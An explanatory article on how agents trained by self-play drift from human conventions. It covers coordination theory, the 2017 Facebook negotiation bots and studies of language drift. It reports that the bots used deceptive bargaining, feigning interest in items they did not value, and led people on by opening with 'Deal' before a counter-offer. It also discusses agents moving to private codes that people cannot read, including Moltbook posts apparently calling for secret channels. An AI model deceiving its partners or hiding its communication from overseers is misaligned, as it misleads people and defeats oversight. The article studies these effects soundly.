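# Self-Play Drift Away from Human Conventions in Negotiation and Coordination Agents

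## Why agents trained with copies of themselves can fail with people

In self-play, a computer program learns a game or shared task by practising against or alongside copies of itself, without human players or records of human play. Programs trained largely in this way have reached superhuman strength at chess, Go and poker. Researchers have since tried the method on negotiation, teamwork and communication, where programs that practise only with their own copies can cooperate almost perfectly with each other and still be poor partners for people. This happens because self-play rewards any set of signals and habits that works between copies, whether or not people use it.

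### Policies, rewards and equilibria

An agent is a program that chooses actions based on what it observes. Its policy is the rule it uses to choose those actions or set their probabilities. For a very small task, the policy might be "brake when the light is red". The designer defines a reward, which is a number assigned to what happens, such as one point for a journey without a crash. In reinforcement learning, the agent acts, receives rewards and adjusts its policy to make actions that led to high reward more likely. For example, a simulated car might steer at random at first but learn to keep to the road after a million trips. In self-play, the other cars on the simulated road run the same policy, so every adjustment changes all of them.

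In game theory, a best response is the policy that scores highest against a fixed set of partners or opponents. If all other drivers keep left, for example, the best response is to keep left. Nash (1951), in *Non-Cooperative Games*, defined an equilibrium as a set of strategies, one per player, in which each is a best response to the rest. Everyone keeping left is an equilibrium, and so is everyone keeping right. If self-play converges, it converges to an equilibrium, as Lerer and Peysakhovich (2019) note in *Learning Existing Social Conventions via Observationally Augmented Self-Play*, but this causes problems when a game has several equilibria.

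### What a convention is

The philosopher David Lewis gave the standard account of such cases in *Convention* (1969). He started from coordination problems, in which people gain by matching their actions and can do so in more than one way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007) gives the example of two friends who want to dine together at either of two restaurants and don't care which. Each gets a payoff of 1 if they arrive at the same place and 0 if they do not. Lewis calls a regularity in behaviour a convention when everyone conforms to it, everyone expects the others to conform, everyone has roughly the same preferences about the possible outcomes, and everyone prefers general conformity so long as nearly all the others conform. There must also be an alternative regularity that people would have preferred to follow if nearly all the others had followed it, which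 makes the convention arbitrary. Finally, all of this must be common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows it, knows that everyone knows it, and so on.

Philosophers have attacked nearly every clause, and one objection, from Tyler Burge, bears directly on machines. Burge imagined an isolated people who believe that theirs is the only possible language. He argued that they still follow conventions, because their language is arbitrary whether or not they know it. On that view, agents can have a convention without any beliefs about alternatives, as long as their shared way of acting or signalling works because everyone follows it and another would have worked as well. A convention also may not require a group. *Convention for One Thought* (2026) argues that a single person can form conventions that coordinate past and future selves. Self-play is a close mechanical parallel, since a single policy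 plays both sides and develops its habits by interacting with itself.

### Why self-play is safe in two-player zero-sum games

In a two-player zero-sum game, one player's gain is exactly the other's loss. Suppose that strategies x and y form an equilibrium in which the first player receives v on average. The second player does best by minimizing the first player's payoff, and y is a best response to x, so a first player who uses x receives at least v on average against any opponent, expert or beginner. If neither seat has an advantage, v is zero, and a player who uses x cannot lose on average.

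The same reasoning shows that strategies from separately found equilibria can be combined. Suppose a second training run finds the equilibrium (x′, y′), worth v′ to the first player. If the first player plays x against y′, they get at least v, because x guarantees that much, and at most v′, because x′ is the best response to y′. So v is no greater than v′. Pairing x′ with y gives the reverse inequality, so the two values are equal, and (x, y′) and (x′, y) are equilibria too. Nash called this property interchangeability, and *Zero Sum Games* (Rubinstein, 2005) derives it for every strictly competitive game that has an equilibrium. In these games, an agent can therefore find its half of an equilibrium without training with people and then play it against a person.

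The guarantee does not extend to taking full advantage of a weak opponent. A rock-paper-scissors player who picks each option at random a third of the time will break even on average against someone who always plays rock, while a player who had studied that opponent would win every round. The guarantee also holds only for an equilibrium strategy, which a crude training procedure may never reach. In games with hidden information, such as poker, simple self-play can cycle among strategies and end with one that opponents can exploit, according to *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a survey of the field. Designers of poker programs therefore use algorithms with better convergence. Within these limits, the theory explains why unfamiliar human play did so little harm in the famous board-game matches.

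Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019), in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, use two small decision trees to show what changes when the players share a goal. In the competitive tree, the agent plans for the worst and takes a branch where it expects 3 points, but the human chooses poorly and the agent gets 7. In the cooperative tree, both players receive the same payoff, and the agent takes a branch that leads to 8 if its partner also chooses well. The partner doesn't, and both get 1, the lowest payoff available. An opponent's departure from the expected play can only help an agent at equilibrium, but the first step of the proof relies on the opponent's loss being the agent's gain. That fails when payoffs are shared, so both players can lose nearly everything if the partner does something unexpected.

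### Choosing a side of the road

An agent can play without mistakes and still be a poor match for its partner. For example, suppose two cars approach each other on an unmarked road, and each keeps left or right. If both keep to their own left or both keep to their own right, they pass safely and each scores 1; otherwise each scores 0. An agent that learns this game by self-play will soon settle on one side, say left, and then score 1 with its copies every time. A second training run, identical except for its random starting numbers, has an even chance of producing an agent that settles on right and also scores 1 with its copies.

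Cross-play tests agents by pairing separate training runs with each other. Suppose each run is equally likely to have learned to drive on the left or the right, and a pair scores 1 for passing safely and 0 for colliding. Two runs then collide half the time, so the average cross-play score is 0.5. Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues (2026), in *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?*, describe the usual measure, which subtracts the average cross-play score from the average score of runs paired with themselves. A large gap is read as a sign that agents rely on arbitrary conventions. Here the gap is 1 minus 0.5, or 0.5. They still describe such conventions as the typical product of off-the-shelf training methods. In a ten-car traffic simulation by Lerer and Peysakhovich, separate runs did settle on opposite sides of the road.

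Most cooperative tasks contain many such choices. Suppose that a task needs ten independent conventions, each with two equally good versions, and that partners succeed only if all ten match. Agents from each training run still score 1 with their own copies, but the chance that two separate runs match is 1 in 1,024. With five versions of each convention, it is below 1 in 9 million. Real tasks are often easier, because a single mismatch may lose only part of the score and partners who meet repeatedly can adjust. *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Treutlein, Dennis and colleagues, 2021) describes earlier work in which agents choose randomly among equally good actions until they happen to match, then keep those choices. That works when a failed attempt does little harm, but it is dangerous when, for example, drivers must avoid oncoming traffic.

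More computing power does not help, because keeping left and keeping right both already earn the highest possible self-play score, so further training has nothing to correct. The agent needs to know which side the local people use, and the game does not contain that information. With ten two-way conventions, the agent lacks ten such facts. *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues, 2022) argues that in games involving cooperation, self-play cannot guarantee good results with people even given infinite computation and memory. In its clearest example, agents that invent a language from scratch, guided only by success, would almost certainly not arrive at English.

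Zero-shot coordination means cooperating with a new partner without practicing together first, as when two strangers' cars meet on that unmarked road. In *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020) posed it as a problem for designers who may agree on a learning method but cannot compare the policies it produces. In some games, such as the paper's lever game, such a method can steer every run to an option whose payoff no other option shares. The two sides of the road are equally good, so no such option exists there.

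Gessler, Ellis and colleagues (2025), in *OvercookedV2*, defend cross-play as an easier substitute for testing with people, because if runs of one method cannot work with each other, they are unlikely to work with a human. A high cross-play score is much weaker evidence that agents will work with people. If a quirk of a learning method made every run drive on the left, the method would earn a perfect cross-play score, but its cars would crash in any country that drives on the right.

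### Drift from a human starting point

A designer can supply the missing facts through behavioural cloning, which is supervised training of a policy to predict what humans did in recorded play. If recordings from a country lane show drivers pulling to the right nine times in ten, the clone pulls right with probability 0.9. A clone can also serve as a human proxy, a program that stands in for a person when an agent is trained or tested. But copying people is not always the best way to cooperate with them. The clone matches one of these drivers 82 percent of the time (0.9 × 0.9 plus 0.1 × 0.1), while an agent that always pulls right, which is the best response, matches 90 percent of the time.

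Self-play from this starting point would improve the clone and probably keep it driving on the right, but it could erode other human habits. Suppose that the clone also signals before turning, that signaling slightly reduces its reward, and that copies can learn to predict each other's turns from position alone. Dropping the signal then raises the self-play score but makes the clone's turns harder for a human driver to predict. Such movement away from human language or conventions during training is called drift. Bakhtin and colleagues report that starting self-play from a human-imitating policy gave better results with human-like players than starting from scratch, but training still moved the agent away from play compatible with people.

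Strictly, only an agent that began from human data can drift from human conventions, because an agent trained from scratch never had them. Both may look equally strange to a human partner, but the first needs a way to keep the conventions it learned, while the second still has to learn them.

To limit an agent's drift, researchers need to measure it. They commonly use KL divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. For an agent's policy π and a human-imitating policy τ, it is the sum over all actions a of π(a) × log(π(a)/τ(a)). On the country lane, an agent that pulls right nine times in ten, as human drivers do, has a divergence of zero. One that always pulls right has a divergence of about 0.11 (in natural logarithms), and one that always pulls left has about 2.3. Adopting the opposite convention therefore counts as a departure some twenty times larger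 than making the human habit more consistent, which is a useful change. Human-regularized self-play subtracts a multiple of this divergence from the reward, which penalizes the agent for departing from τ, a fixed policy called the anchor policy.

### Unfamiliar conventions and unfamiliar situations

An agent can score poorly with a person even when both follow the same conventions, because the person may lead it into a situation that never arose in training. For example, a self-driving car trained with copies of itself may keep to the correct side of the road and still fail when a human driver stops in the lane to let a dog cross, because its copies never stopped in the lane during training.

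Gessler and colleagues built a toy problem, the Button Game, to isolate this second cause. Alice sees a cat or a dog and presses one of several buttons. A numbered bulb lights up, and the number is odd for one animal and even for the other, whichever button she pressed. Bob sees the bulb and guesses the animal, gaining 10 points if he is right and losing 10 if he is wrong. They don't need to agree on a code, because Bob can always identify the animal from whether the number is odd or even. Yet when the researchers trained ten pairs by self-play and then swapped partners, the new pairs failed. Each Bob had learned about only the few bulbs lit by the buttons his original partner favoured. A Bob trained as a best response to an Alice who pressed buttons at random scored perfectly with every partner.

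Wider experience can fix an agent without human data if its only problem is unfamiliar situations, but it cannot teach the agent an arbitrary human convention, such as which side of the road a country drives on. Poor performance with people is therefore not enough to show whether an agent needed information about people or just more varied practice. Training can also stop at a bad policy, which Gessler and colleagues count as a separate failure because it has nothing to do with coordination.

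### Three places for people

The proposed remedies differ on whether an agent must learn from human data or play with humans to become skilled at dealing with people. Human data means recordings or text used in training, such as footage of traffic. When an agent trains with live humans, they interact with it while it is still learning, for example by sharing the road, and their reactions change its policy. Human testers interact with the agent only after it has finished learning, and their scores don't change it.

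Accounts of a system that "works with humans" often fail to distinguish between learning from human data, practising with humans and being tested with them. CICERO, an agent that negotiates in the board game Diplomacy, learned from recorded human games and was then tested with human players in an online league, as Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues describe in *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (2022). Zero-shot coordination, as Hu and colleagues define it, gives the agents no behavioural data, though they also tested the result with human players. An agent that practises with a human proxy has used human data indirectly but has not practised with a human, and the proxy cannot react in ways that its recordings did not prepare it for.

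The road example shows that when a habit is purely arbitrary, an agent has to get some information about it from the people who have it, whether through recordings, written text or a few moments of watching them drive. It leaves open how much of human cooperation is arbitrary, and how little information an agent would need to identify the rest.

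## The 2017 Facebook negotiation bots

The best-known case of drift from human language comes from Facebook's AI research laboratory. *Deal or No Deal?* (Lewis, Yarats and colleagues, 2017) describes programs trained to bargain in written English. The programs first learned from recorded human negotiations, so they started with human habits, but in some early runs they drifted away from English. The published version kept its English and still bargained badly with people, for a different reason.

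### Dividing books, hats and balls

Two players see the same pool of five to seven objects (books, hats and balls) and must divide it by exchanging messages. Each player has private values for the objects, and each player's values add up to 10 across the pool. Every object is worth something to at least one player and some are worth something to both, so they can't both score 10.

In one of the recorded games, the pool held one book, one hat and three balls. The first player valued the book at 6, the hat at 4 and each ball at 0. The second valued the book at 3, the hat at 1 and each ball at 2. If the first player takes the book and the hat, the scores are 10 and 6. If they take the book and one ball instead, the scores are 6 and 5, which is worse for both. Players therefore gain by finding out what the other wants, although each has a reason to be guarded about their own preferences.

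When one player announces a deal, both separately record who gets what, and both score zero if their records differ. The players may also give up after ten turns, in which case both score zero. The game therefore falls between the two kinds compared in the previous section. The players compete over the objects, but a partner who refuses to deal leaves the agent with nothing, so an equilibrium strategy doesn't give the agent the guarantee it would have in a zero-sum game.

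Lewis and colleagues collected 5,808 dialogues on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid jobs. They paid workers 15 cents per dialogue and 5 cents more for a maximum score. The human pairs took 6.6 turns on average, reached a deal 80.1 percent of the time and averaged 6.0 points each. The researchers set aside 252 of the 2,236 scenarios for testing.

### Learning to imitate people

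The first stage was behavioural cloning. The researchers turned each dialogue into two training examples, one from each player's side. Each example contained six numbers giving the count and value of each type of object, then the conversation with markers showing who wrote what, and then the division. A recurrent neural network, which processes text one word at a time and carries forward a running summary, learned to predict each word from the words before it and the player's values. A separate part of the network learned to predict the deal from the finished conversation.

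The resulting network was fluent but far too agreeable. Mike Lewis's talk slides, *Deal of No Deal?*, show it accepting when its partner proposes to take everything. The network had learned to write what people tend to write, and its training did not reward it for scoring points. People also have only a few ways of accepting an offer and many ways of making a new one, so a network that favours probable messages will often favour acceptance. When the network talked with itself, 76 percent of its messages were word-for-word copies of messages in the human data.

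### Rewarding the final score

In the second stage, the researchers used reinforcement learning to train the network to score points. One copy, agent A, negotiated with another, agent B. After each negotiation, the REINFORCE algorithm adjusted A's policy according to A's final score.

The algorithm first compares A's score r with μ, the average score so far. It then gives a weight to every word that A wrote:

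R(xₜ) = γ^(T−t) × (r − μ)

Here xₜ is the word at position t, T is the length of the dialogue and γ is 0.95, so words near the end count for more. Finally, the algorithm moves the network's parameters θ in the direction

Σ R(xₜ) × ∇ log p(xₜ | earlier words, A's values)

where the sum runs over A's own words, p is the probability that the network gave to each word, and ∇ log p is the direction of change in θ that raises that probability fastest. A positive weight therefore makes a word more likely in similar circumstances, and a negative weight makes it less likely.

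If A usually scores 6 and has just scored 8, the last word of the dialogue gets a weight of 2, and a word ten places earlier gets about 1.2. If the talks had collapsed, the last word would have had a weight of −6. Every word in a successful conversation gets credit, even words that didn't help, so the useful ones stand out only over many conversations. The published agent trained on 4,086 conversations.

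The reward r does not depend on whether the words are English. Dhruv Batra, one of the researchers, said in a magazine interview quoted by Snopes, "There was no reward to sticking to English language."

### Where the strange language came from

Lewis and colleagues attribute the strange language to training both agents at once in the early runs, reporting that "updating the parameters of both agents led to divergence from human language". This may be because, under the update rule, an agent's words affect its score only through its partner's response. If the partner is a fixed imitation of a person, a phrase that no person would use is unlikely to bring a good deal, so English stays useful. But if the partner is also learning, it can adjust to the odd phrase. The first agent then scores higher by repeating the phrase, and neither agent has an incentive to return to English.

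Nextgov's *What an AI's Non-Human Language Actually Looks Like* (2017), reprinted from *The Atlantic*, quotes the exchange that became famous. The agent Bob opens with "i can i i everything else", followed by a row of full stops. Alice's answer begins "balls have zero to me to me to me" and repeats "to me" until it has appeared eight times. Bob then varies the number of "i"s, but Alice's reply hardly changes.

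The researchers interpreted such repetition as a code. Batra, again in Snopes, explained that an agent might say "the" five times to ask for five copies of an object, much as groups of people invent shorthand. Jeremy Kahn's article *In Moltbook hysteria, former top Facebook researcher sees echoes of 2017 panic* (2026) translates Bob's "i i can i i i everything else" as an offer to take three objects and leave the rest.

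The evidence for this reading is thin. Batra was illustrating how a code could work, not decoding the transcript. Counting also doesn't explain Alice's messages, which repeat "to me" eight times, since the published task never had more than seven objects. A laboratory spokesperson told the article's author that conversations like this sometimes ended in a deal. That is some evidence that the messages carried information, though two agents trained together could also fall into a habitual division that needs no discussion. The linguist Mark Liberman, in Language Log's *balls have zero to me to me to me to me*, compared the text to Google Translate's output when given nonsense, and judged that there was too little information to say whether the bots had anything like a new human language. The researchers established that the agents stopped using English as people do, but it remains unclear how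 much meaning the new messages carried.

The researchers made two changes to preserve the English. They froze agent B as the original human-imitating network, so that only A learned. After every four reinforcement updates, they also gave A one supervised update on human dialogues, which pulled its word choices back towards those of people. The original program had done what the researchers told it to do, and the fault lay in what they had chosen to reward and which agents they had allowed to learn. Some accounts nonetheless describe the changes as a repair, including The Register's *Facebook pulls plug on language-inventing chatbots?*, which reports that the team found and fixed a software bug.

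With these changes, human data entered the training as A's starting point, as the model for its partner, B, and as a regular correction. No person negotiated with A while it was learning, although the researchers note that B could have been a human. They call the procedure self-play, but because B is frozen, A is searching for a best response to a fixed model of human negotiators. This protects A's language, because B responds only to what it learned from people, but A also learns to exploit B's errors in modelling people. Later experiments studied language drift under more controlled conditions.

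### Simulating the rest of the conversation

The third technique, dialogue rollouts, changes how an agent picks its messages without changing the network. Because the network has learned to predict both players' words, the agent can use it to simulate the rest of a negotiation. Before each turn, the agent generates ten candidate messages. For each one, it simulates five complete continuations and averages the points it would receive. It discounts a simulated deal if the two players might record it differently, since that would leave both with nothing. It then sends the candidate with the highest average.

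For example, an agent might compare accepting an offer worth 4 points with asking for another hat. Suppose the simulated partner agrees to the hat in four continuations out of five, earning the agent 8 points each time, and walks away in the fifth, leaving it with 0. Asking then averages 6.4 points, so the agent asks. This estimate depends on how often the simulated partner walks away. If real people did so three times in five, asking would average 3.2 points and the agent should have taken the offer.

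Rollouts also produced what Lewis and colleagues describe as deception. In one game, an agent valued two hats at 5 points each and nothing else. It first asked for everything except the ball, including four books worthless to it. When the human refused, it gave up the books, asked for just the hats and scored 10 to the human's 6. The researchers report "numerous cases" but give no count. This behavior doesn't require an intention to mislead, since the agent sent whichever message led to the most points in simulation, whether or not the message was honest.

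### Results with the imitation model and with people

Lewis and colleagues tested four agents on held-out scenarios, first against the imitation model and then against Mechanical Turk workers. They told the workers that their partners were human, and few seemed to notice that they weren't. In the table, each agent's own score comes first and a failed negotiation counts as zero.

| Agent | Score against imitation model | Deals with imitation model | Score against humans | Deals with humans |
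|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 5.4 to 5.5 | 87.9% | 4.7 to 5.8 | 76.5% |
| Reinforcement learning | 7.1 to 4.2 | 89.9% | 4.3 to 5.0 | 67.3% |
| Rollouts | 7.3 to 5.1 | 92.9% | 5.2 to 5.4 | 72.1% |
| Reinforcement learning and rollouts | 8.3 to 4.2 | 94.4% | 4.6 to 4.2 | 57.2% |

Against the imitation model, the combined agent scored 2.9 points more than plain imitation did and reached a deal in 94.4 percent of negotiations. Against people, it scored 0.1 points less than plain imitation did, and more than four in ten negotiations ended without a deal. The deals it did make with people were good, averaging 8.0 points for the agent and 7.1 for the human. At 8.0 points per deal, the deal rate from simulation would have given it about 7.6 points per negotiation, but it scored 4.6.

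The paper nonetheless reports that the trained agents outperformed the imitation model in negotiations with humans, and Facebook's announcement of the work stated that the best agent matched human negotiators. Both claims hold if performance is measured as the gap between the agent's score and its partner's. The combined agent finished 0.4 points ahead of its human partners, while the imitation model finished 1.1 points behind. But the agents were trained to raise their own scores, and the combined agent got ahead mainly by leaving its partners with less. Together, it and its human partner averaged 8.8 points, compared with 10.5 for the imitation model and its partner and about 12 for two humans. The agent that earned the most against people used rollouts without reinforcement learning.

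This trouble hardly shows in the language measures. Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts a text, and a perplexity of 5 means that the model is on average as unsure as if it were choosing among five equally likely words. On the human test dialogues, the reinforcement-trained model did slightly worse than the imitation model, with a perplexity of 5.86 against 5.47. The researchers also had each agent rank the test set's 2,083 different human messages at each point in a dialogue, to see how highly it placed the one the person actually sent. The average rank was almost the same for imitation (522) and reinforcement learning (518). Adding rollouts worsened it to 844 without reinforcement learning and 860 with it. The researchers point out that such a change may come from different decisions about what to propose, not necessarily from worse English.

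### Why people walked away

Lewis and colleagues attribute the failed deals to aggressive bargaining. The combined agent's conversations with people lasted 7.2 turns on average, against 5.3 for the imitation model, and it tended to keep rephrasing the same demand. That works on a partner who soon gives in, but many people preferred to take zero rather than give in to an opponent who would not budge. In one exchange on Lewis's slides, the agent says four times that it will take the balls and the hat, while the human asks whether it is reading the messages at all.

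The agents also misused phrases that signal agreement. They would open a message with "I agree" or "Deal" and then make a counter-offer, which people found frustrating. The researchers suggest that the agents learned this from the human data, where a message that starts this way is usually the last one and rarely meets further argument. An agent trying to score points could then use the phrase to get an offer accepted. Such a message breaks the convention that "deal" ends the bargaining, but a measure of how probable each word is can easily miss this because every word is good English.

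In *Be Selfish, But Wisely*, Chawla, Wu and colleagues (2023) trained agents on the same dialogues with the same basic method and examined the frozen partner more closely. About 80 percent of the human dialogues end in agreement, so a network that imitates them agrees to almost anything. In one of their examples, it accepts a split that gives the other side 8 points and itself none. An agent that practises with such a partner has no chance to learn that being greedy can lose it the deal.

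To test this explanation, Chawla and colleagues trained a new agent against a different partner, a frozen agent that had become stubborn through standard training. The new agent was still rewarded only for its own points, and both sides got zero if a conversation reached 20 messages without a deal. Roughly 100 people then negotiated with each agent. The standard agent failed to reach a deal in 19.8 percent of conversations and the new one in 9.7 percent. The human partners' average rose from 4.7 to 6.2 points, while the agents' own averages, 5.6 and 5.9, did not differ significantly.

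A second remedy changed the reward by subtracting three quarters of the gap between the two players' scores. Agents trained on this fairer reward failed to reach a deal only 5 to 6 percent of the time, whichever partner they had trained with. But when the researchers trained a selfish agent against one of these fairer agents, it failed in 24.4 percent of its conversations with people, more often than the standard agent. Changing the training partner therefore helped only if the new partner resisted.

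This failure differs from the driving example, where agents cooperate perfectly with copies of themselves but collide with strangers. When Chawla and colleagues paired the standard agent with a copy of itself, both kept repeating their demands until time ran out. The standard agent did well against more yielding partners, such as the imitation model and the agents trained on the fairer reward. It did not lack an arbitrary convention, and the researchers more than halved the failures with people without adding human data or live human practice. The bots' two problems therefore had different solutions. Human data kept the messages readable, and practice with a partner who refuses taught the agent to compromise.

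Chawla and colleagues also tried to train an agent against partners with different personalities, which might have taught it when to push for more and when to concede. They report that training became unstable when the partner varied.

### The "shut down" story

Newslaundry's *How the story of Facebook “shutting” its AI after bots invent own* (2017) gives a timeline of how a different account reached the public. Facebook announced the research on 14 June 2017. On 14 July, the design magazine *Co.Design* ran an article about machines inventing languages that included part of the garbled exchange. Over the next two weeks, Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg argued in public about whether AI threatened humanity. Between 30 July and 1 August, news outlets around the world reported that Facebook had shut down an AI after it began speaking its own language, and some claimed in headlines that engineers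 had panicked. Many of the outlets used the lines that *Co.Design* had printed.

Batra replied on 31 July, calling the coverage "clickbaity and irresponsible". In a longer extract in The Logical Indian's *Did Facebook Shut Down A “Creepy AI” For Inventing Its Own Language?* (2017), he explains that agents often find unintuitive ways to maximize a reward, and that changing an experiment's parameters is not the same as shutting down AI. If it were, he adds, every AI researcher would be shutting down AI whenever they stopped a job on a machine. Mike Lewis told Snopes that there had been "no panic" and that the project was still going. The team had stopped the experiments in which the bots misused English, because it wanted bots that could talk to people, and then changed the training.

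The dates support them. The paper published in June already described the frozen partner and the supervised updates, more than six weeks before the headlines about an emergency. The researchers had already dealt with the problem, and they gave it only a few sentences because the paper was about something else.

### Why Moltbook is different

Similar alarmed headlines appeared in early 2026, after some agents on Moltbook seemed to call for encrypted channels or a secret language that people could not follow. Moltbook is a discussion site where only AI agents may post and humans may only read. Batra told Kahn that the reaction felt like watching the same movie again, with people reading intention into behaviour that has a mechanical explanation. Facebook's parent company, Meta, bought the site in March, according to a Reuters report that *Form Without Function* (2026) cites.

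The mechanism differs from the one in 2017, however. The Facebook bots drifted because reinforcement learning kept changing their parameters to suit each other. Kahn points out that the agents on Moltbook run on finished language models, whose parameters stay fixed however much they post. Such a model writes a likely continuation of the text it is given. Its training text includes a lot of science fiction about conspiring robots, many human requests to continue a chat in private and, as Batra noted, probably the coverage of his own experiment. A post in plain English that proposes a secret language is therefore an imitation of human writing and doesn't show that the agents have moved away from it.

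Kahn cites a researcher who traced two of the three most widely shared screenshots to human accounts marketing AI messaging apps and found that the third showed a post that did not exist.

*What Do AI Agents Talk About?* (Dube, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) examined 361,605 Moltbook posts and the software that most of the agents use. Each time an agent writes, the software builds a new input from instructions, a description of the agent's personality, stored notes and whatever the agent is reading. For a typical agent, the fixed material came to about 25,300 tokens (words or pieces of words), so a 200-token post made up less than 0.8 percent of the input. The software then drops what the agent has read unless the agent deliberately saves it. One post can still influence the next reply, and agents can pass phrases along, but no process rewards a successful code and makes it more likely next time.

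A shared code would also leave traces in the vocabulary. Li, Li and Zhou (2026) counted the words and short phrases that appeared on Moltbook and vanished from it each day in *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* After an initial burst, new ones kept appearing and old ones kept disappearing at a steady rate, with no sign of the agents settling on a shared vocabulary. Individual agents barely changed their writing in response to those they interacted with. These averages over a huge site could hide a code between two agents, but they show nothing like the mutual adjustment that garbled Bob and Alice's English.

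Companies currently run these agents with fixed parameters, but that could change. Kahn considers it quite likely that agents that kept learning by reinforcement while working together would develop private ways of communicating that people would struggle to read.

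## How language changes when only success is rewarded

Nobody could tell how much meaning Bob and Alice's garbled messages carried, because there was no record of what each one was supposed to convey. Researchers have since studied drift in simpler tasks, where they know the intended meaning of every message and can check whether a person would understand it.

### How two phrases can swap meanings

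*Multitasking Inhibits Semantic Drift* (Jacob, Lewis and Andreas, 2021) analyses one of the smallest possible cases. A speaker sees a triangle or a square and sends either "push red" or "push blue". A listener reads the message and pushes a red or a blue button. Both score 1 if the listener pushes red for a triangle or blue for a square, and 0 otherwise. The score depends on the shape and the button but not on the message, so a pair that has swapped the two phrases does as well as a pair that uses them with their English meanings.

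Let s be the probability that the speaker sends the phrase English calls for, and l the probability that the listener takes a phrase in its English sense. The pair succeeds when both follow English or both do the opposite:

success = s × l + (1 − s) × (1 − l)

Suppose the speaker follows English with probability s and the listener with probability l. Training changes s at a rate proportional to l − ½, and l at a rate proportional to s − ½, so each agent moves towards English only if the other follows it more than half the time. Jacob and colleagues prove that the pair ends up with swapped meanings whenever s + l starts below 1.

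Suppose the listener mostly follows English at the start, with l at 0.6, but the speaker mostly doesn't, with s at 0.3. They succeed 46 percent of the time. The speaker first moves towards English, but the listener moves away from it twice as fast. Once l falls below ½, the speaker moves away from English too. The pair's success rises throughout and reaches 100 percent, but by then the listener pushes blue when a person tells it to push red.

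Freezing the listener at 0.6 would preserve the English, because the speaker would then do best by following it. It would also limit success to 60 percent, since the listener could never correct its mistakes. The remedies below are meant to let both agents improve without changing the language together.

### Grammar, word meaning and interpretation

Lazaridou, Potapenko and Tieleman (2020), in *Multi-agent Communication meets Natural Language*, distinguish three kinds of drift. They used a game in which a speaker describes one of two cartoon scenes and a listener picks the scene described, so random guessing succeeds half the time. They trained several speakers with a program as the listener, then collected 400 guesses from human listeners for each speaker.

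Structural drift is the loss of grammar and fluency. One speaker, which started from a model trained on human captions, produced "it is camping camping" followed by more repetition. A language model can detect this drift because it assigns such text a low probability.

In semantic drift, a sentence may be fluent, but a word in it no longer has its usual meaning. One speaker used "tree" to mean the ground and wrote "the tent is in the tree". Detecting this requires comparing the message with the picture it describes.

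Pragmatic drift occurs when the trained listener interprets a message differently than a person would, even if the message is good English and true. One speaker sent "Mike has a hat" when Mike had a hat in both scenes. A person could only guess which scene was meant, but the trained listener chose correctly. The researchers suggest that the pair might have come to use the sentence to mean a yellow hat, or even to signal a difference in brightness.

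To isolate pragmatic drift, one experiment made a speaker choose among captions that people had written for the target scene. When both agents' vision networks stayed fixed during training, the trained listener succeeded 88 percent of the time and human listeners 92 percent. When training also adjusted those networks, the trained listener rose to 96 percent and human listeners fell to 88 percent. The fall is small, but the agents' improvement clearly did not help people. Checking the messages for grammar or truth would not have revealed the problem, because every message was grammatical and true.

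### Codes invented from scratch

Agents that start without human language show what kinds of code develop when only success is rewarded. In *Natural Language Does Not Emerge 'Naturally' in Multi-Agent Dialog* (Kottur, Moura and colleagues, 2017), one agent sees an object with one of four colours, one of four shapes and one of four styles, such as a solid red square. The other agent must find out two of these attributes by asking two questions. Each question and each answer is a single symbol. The researchers trained pairs of agents on 80 percent of the 64 possible objects and tested them on the rest. Every pair solved all the training cases.

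When each agent had 64 symbols, the answering agent mostly ignored the questions and gave each object its own code. This failed on new objects, where the pair found both attributes only 25.6 percent of the time. The researchers then allowed three symbols for questions and twelve for answers, enough for one word per attribute and one per value. The agents still didn't use them that way. An answer's meaning depended on the round in which it was given, and success on new objects rose to 38.5 percent.

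Finally, Kottur and colleagues cut the answers to four symbols and erased the answering agent's memory between rounds. The agent could no longer tell the rounds apart, so each symbol had to mean the same thing in both. For example, it always used 1 for blue when asked about colour. Success on new objects rose to 74.4 percent. The code's structure was now more like that of a language, but someone would still have to tell a human reader that Y asks about shape. Restrictions on memory and vocabulary can make a code more orderly, but they give agents no information about which words people use.

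### Measuring drift through translation

*Countering Language Drift via Visual Grounding* (Lee, Cho and Kiela, 2019) measured the drift of whole sentences. In its translation game, one agent translated a French caption into English, and a second translated that English into German. Both had already learned from human translations of talks. The first agent's reward was the log-probability that the second assigned to the correct German, with no direct reward for writing natural English.

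The researchers scored both translations with BLEU, which measures overlap with a human translation on a scale from 0 to 100. Training both agents raised the German score from 16.30 to 24.51 and cut the English score from 27.18 to 12.38. Training only the second agent raised the German score to 22.37 without changing the English score, so about three quarters of the German gain required no drift.

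In one run, "punk" came to mean "child". The first agent used it in 15 of the 35 test captions whose human English version contained "child", although nothing in the training data linked the two words. The second agent still produced the correct German word, "kind".

Lee and colleagues first tried rewarding fluency, as measured by a separate English language model. This kept the sentences looking like English but barely improved their content. The agent reproduced 72 percent of the articles and similar words in human translations, up from 57 percent, but only 39 percent of the nouns, up from 38 percent. "Punk" and similar swaps became less common but did not disappear.

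The researchers then added a reward for English that helped another model match the sentence to its photograph. The share of nouns rose to 43 percent, and the researchers found no more such swaps. This reward ties words to things visible in the photograph, but the agents can still change words that don't help identify it.

### Relearning the language in short bursts

In *Countering Language Drift with Seeded Iterated Learning* (2020), Lu, Singhal and colleagues used the same translation game but changed the order of training. They copied the first agent, the student, to make a teacher. The teacher trained with the second agent for 4,000 steps on task success alone, then translated French captions into English. The student imitated these translations for only 200 steps, and the second agent then had 300 steps to adjust to the student. The next round started from this student.

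The method relies on keeping the imitation period short, because a student with little time picks up the teacher's regular patterns more readily than its oddities. After most rounds, the student's English was more probable than the teacher's. The researchers compared this method with mixing human translations into the training, much as the Facebook team did with human dialogues.

| Experiment and training | English BLEU | German BLEU |
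|---|---|---|
| Lee and colleagues: before the game | 27.18 | 16.30 |
| Both agents learn from success | 12.38 | 24.51 |
| With a fluency reward | 23.60 | 27.67 |
| With fluency and picture rewards | 24.75 | 28.08 |
| Lu and colleagues: before the game | 29.39 | 15.68 |
| Both agents learn from success | 14.50 | 27.11 |
| With human translations mixed in | 29.73 | 27.35 |
| Seeded iterated learning | 29.40 | 28.29 |

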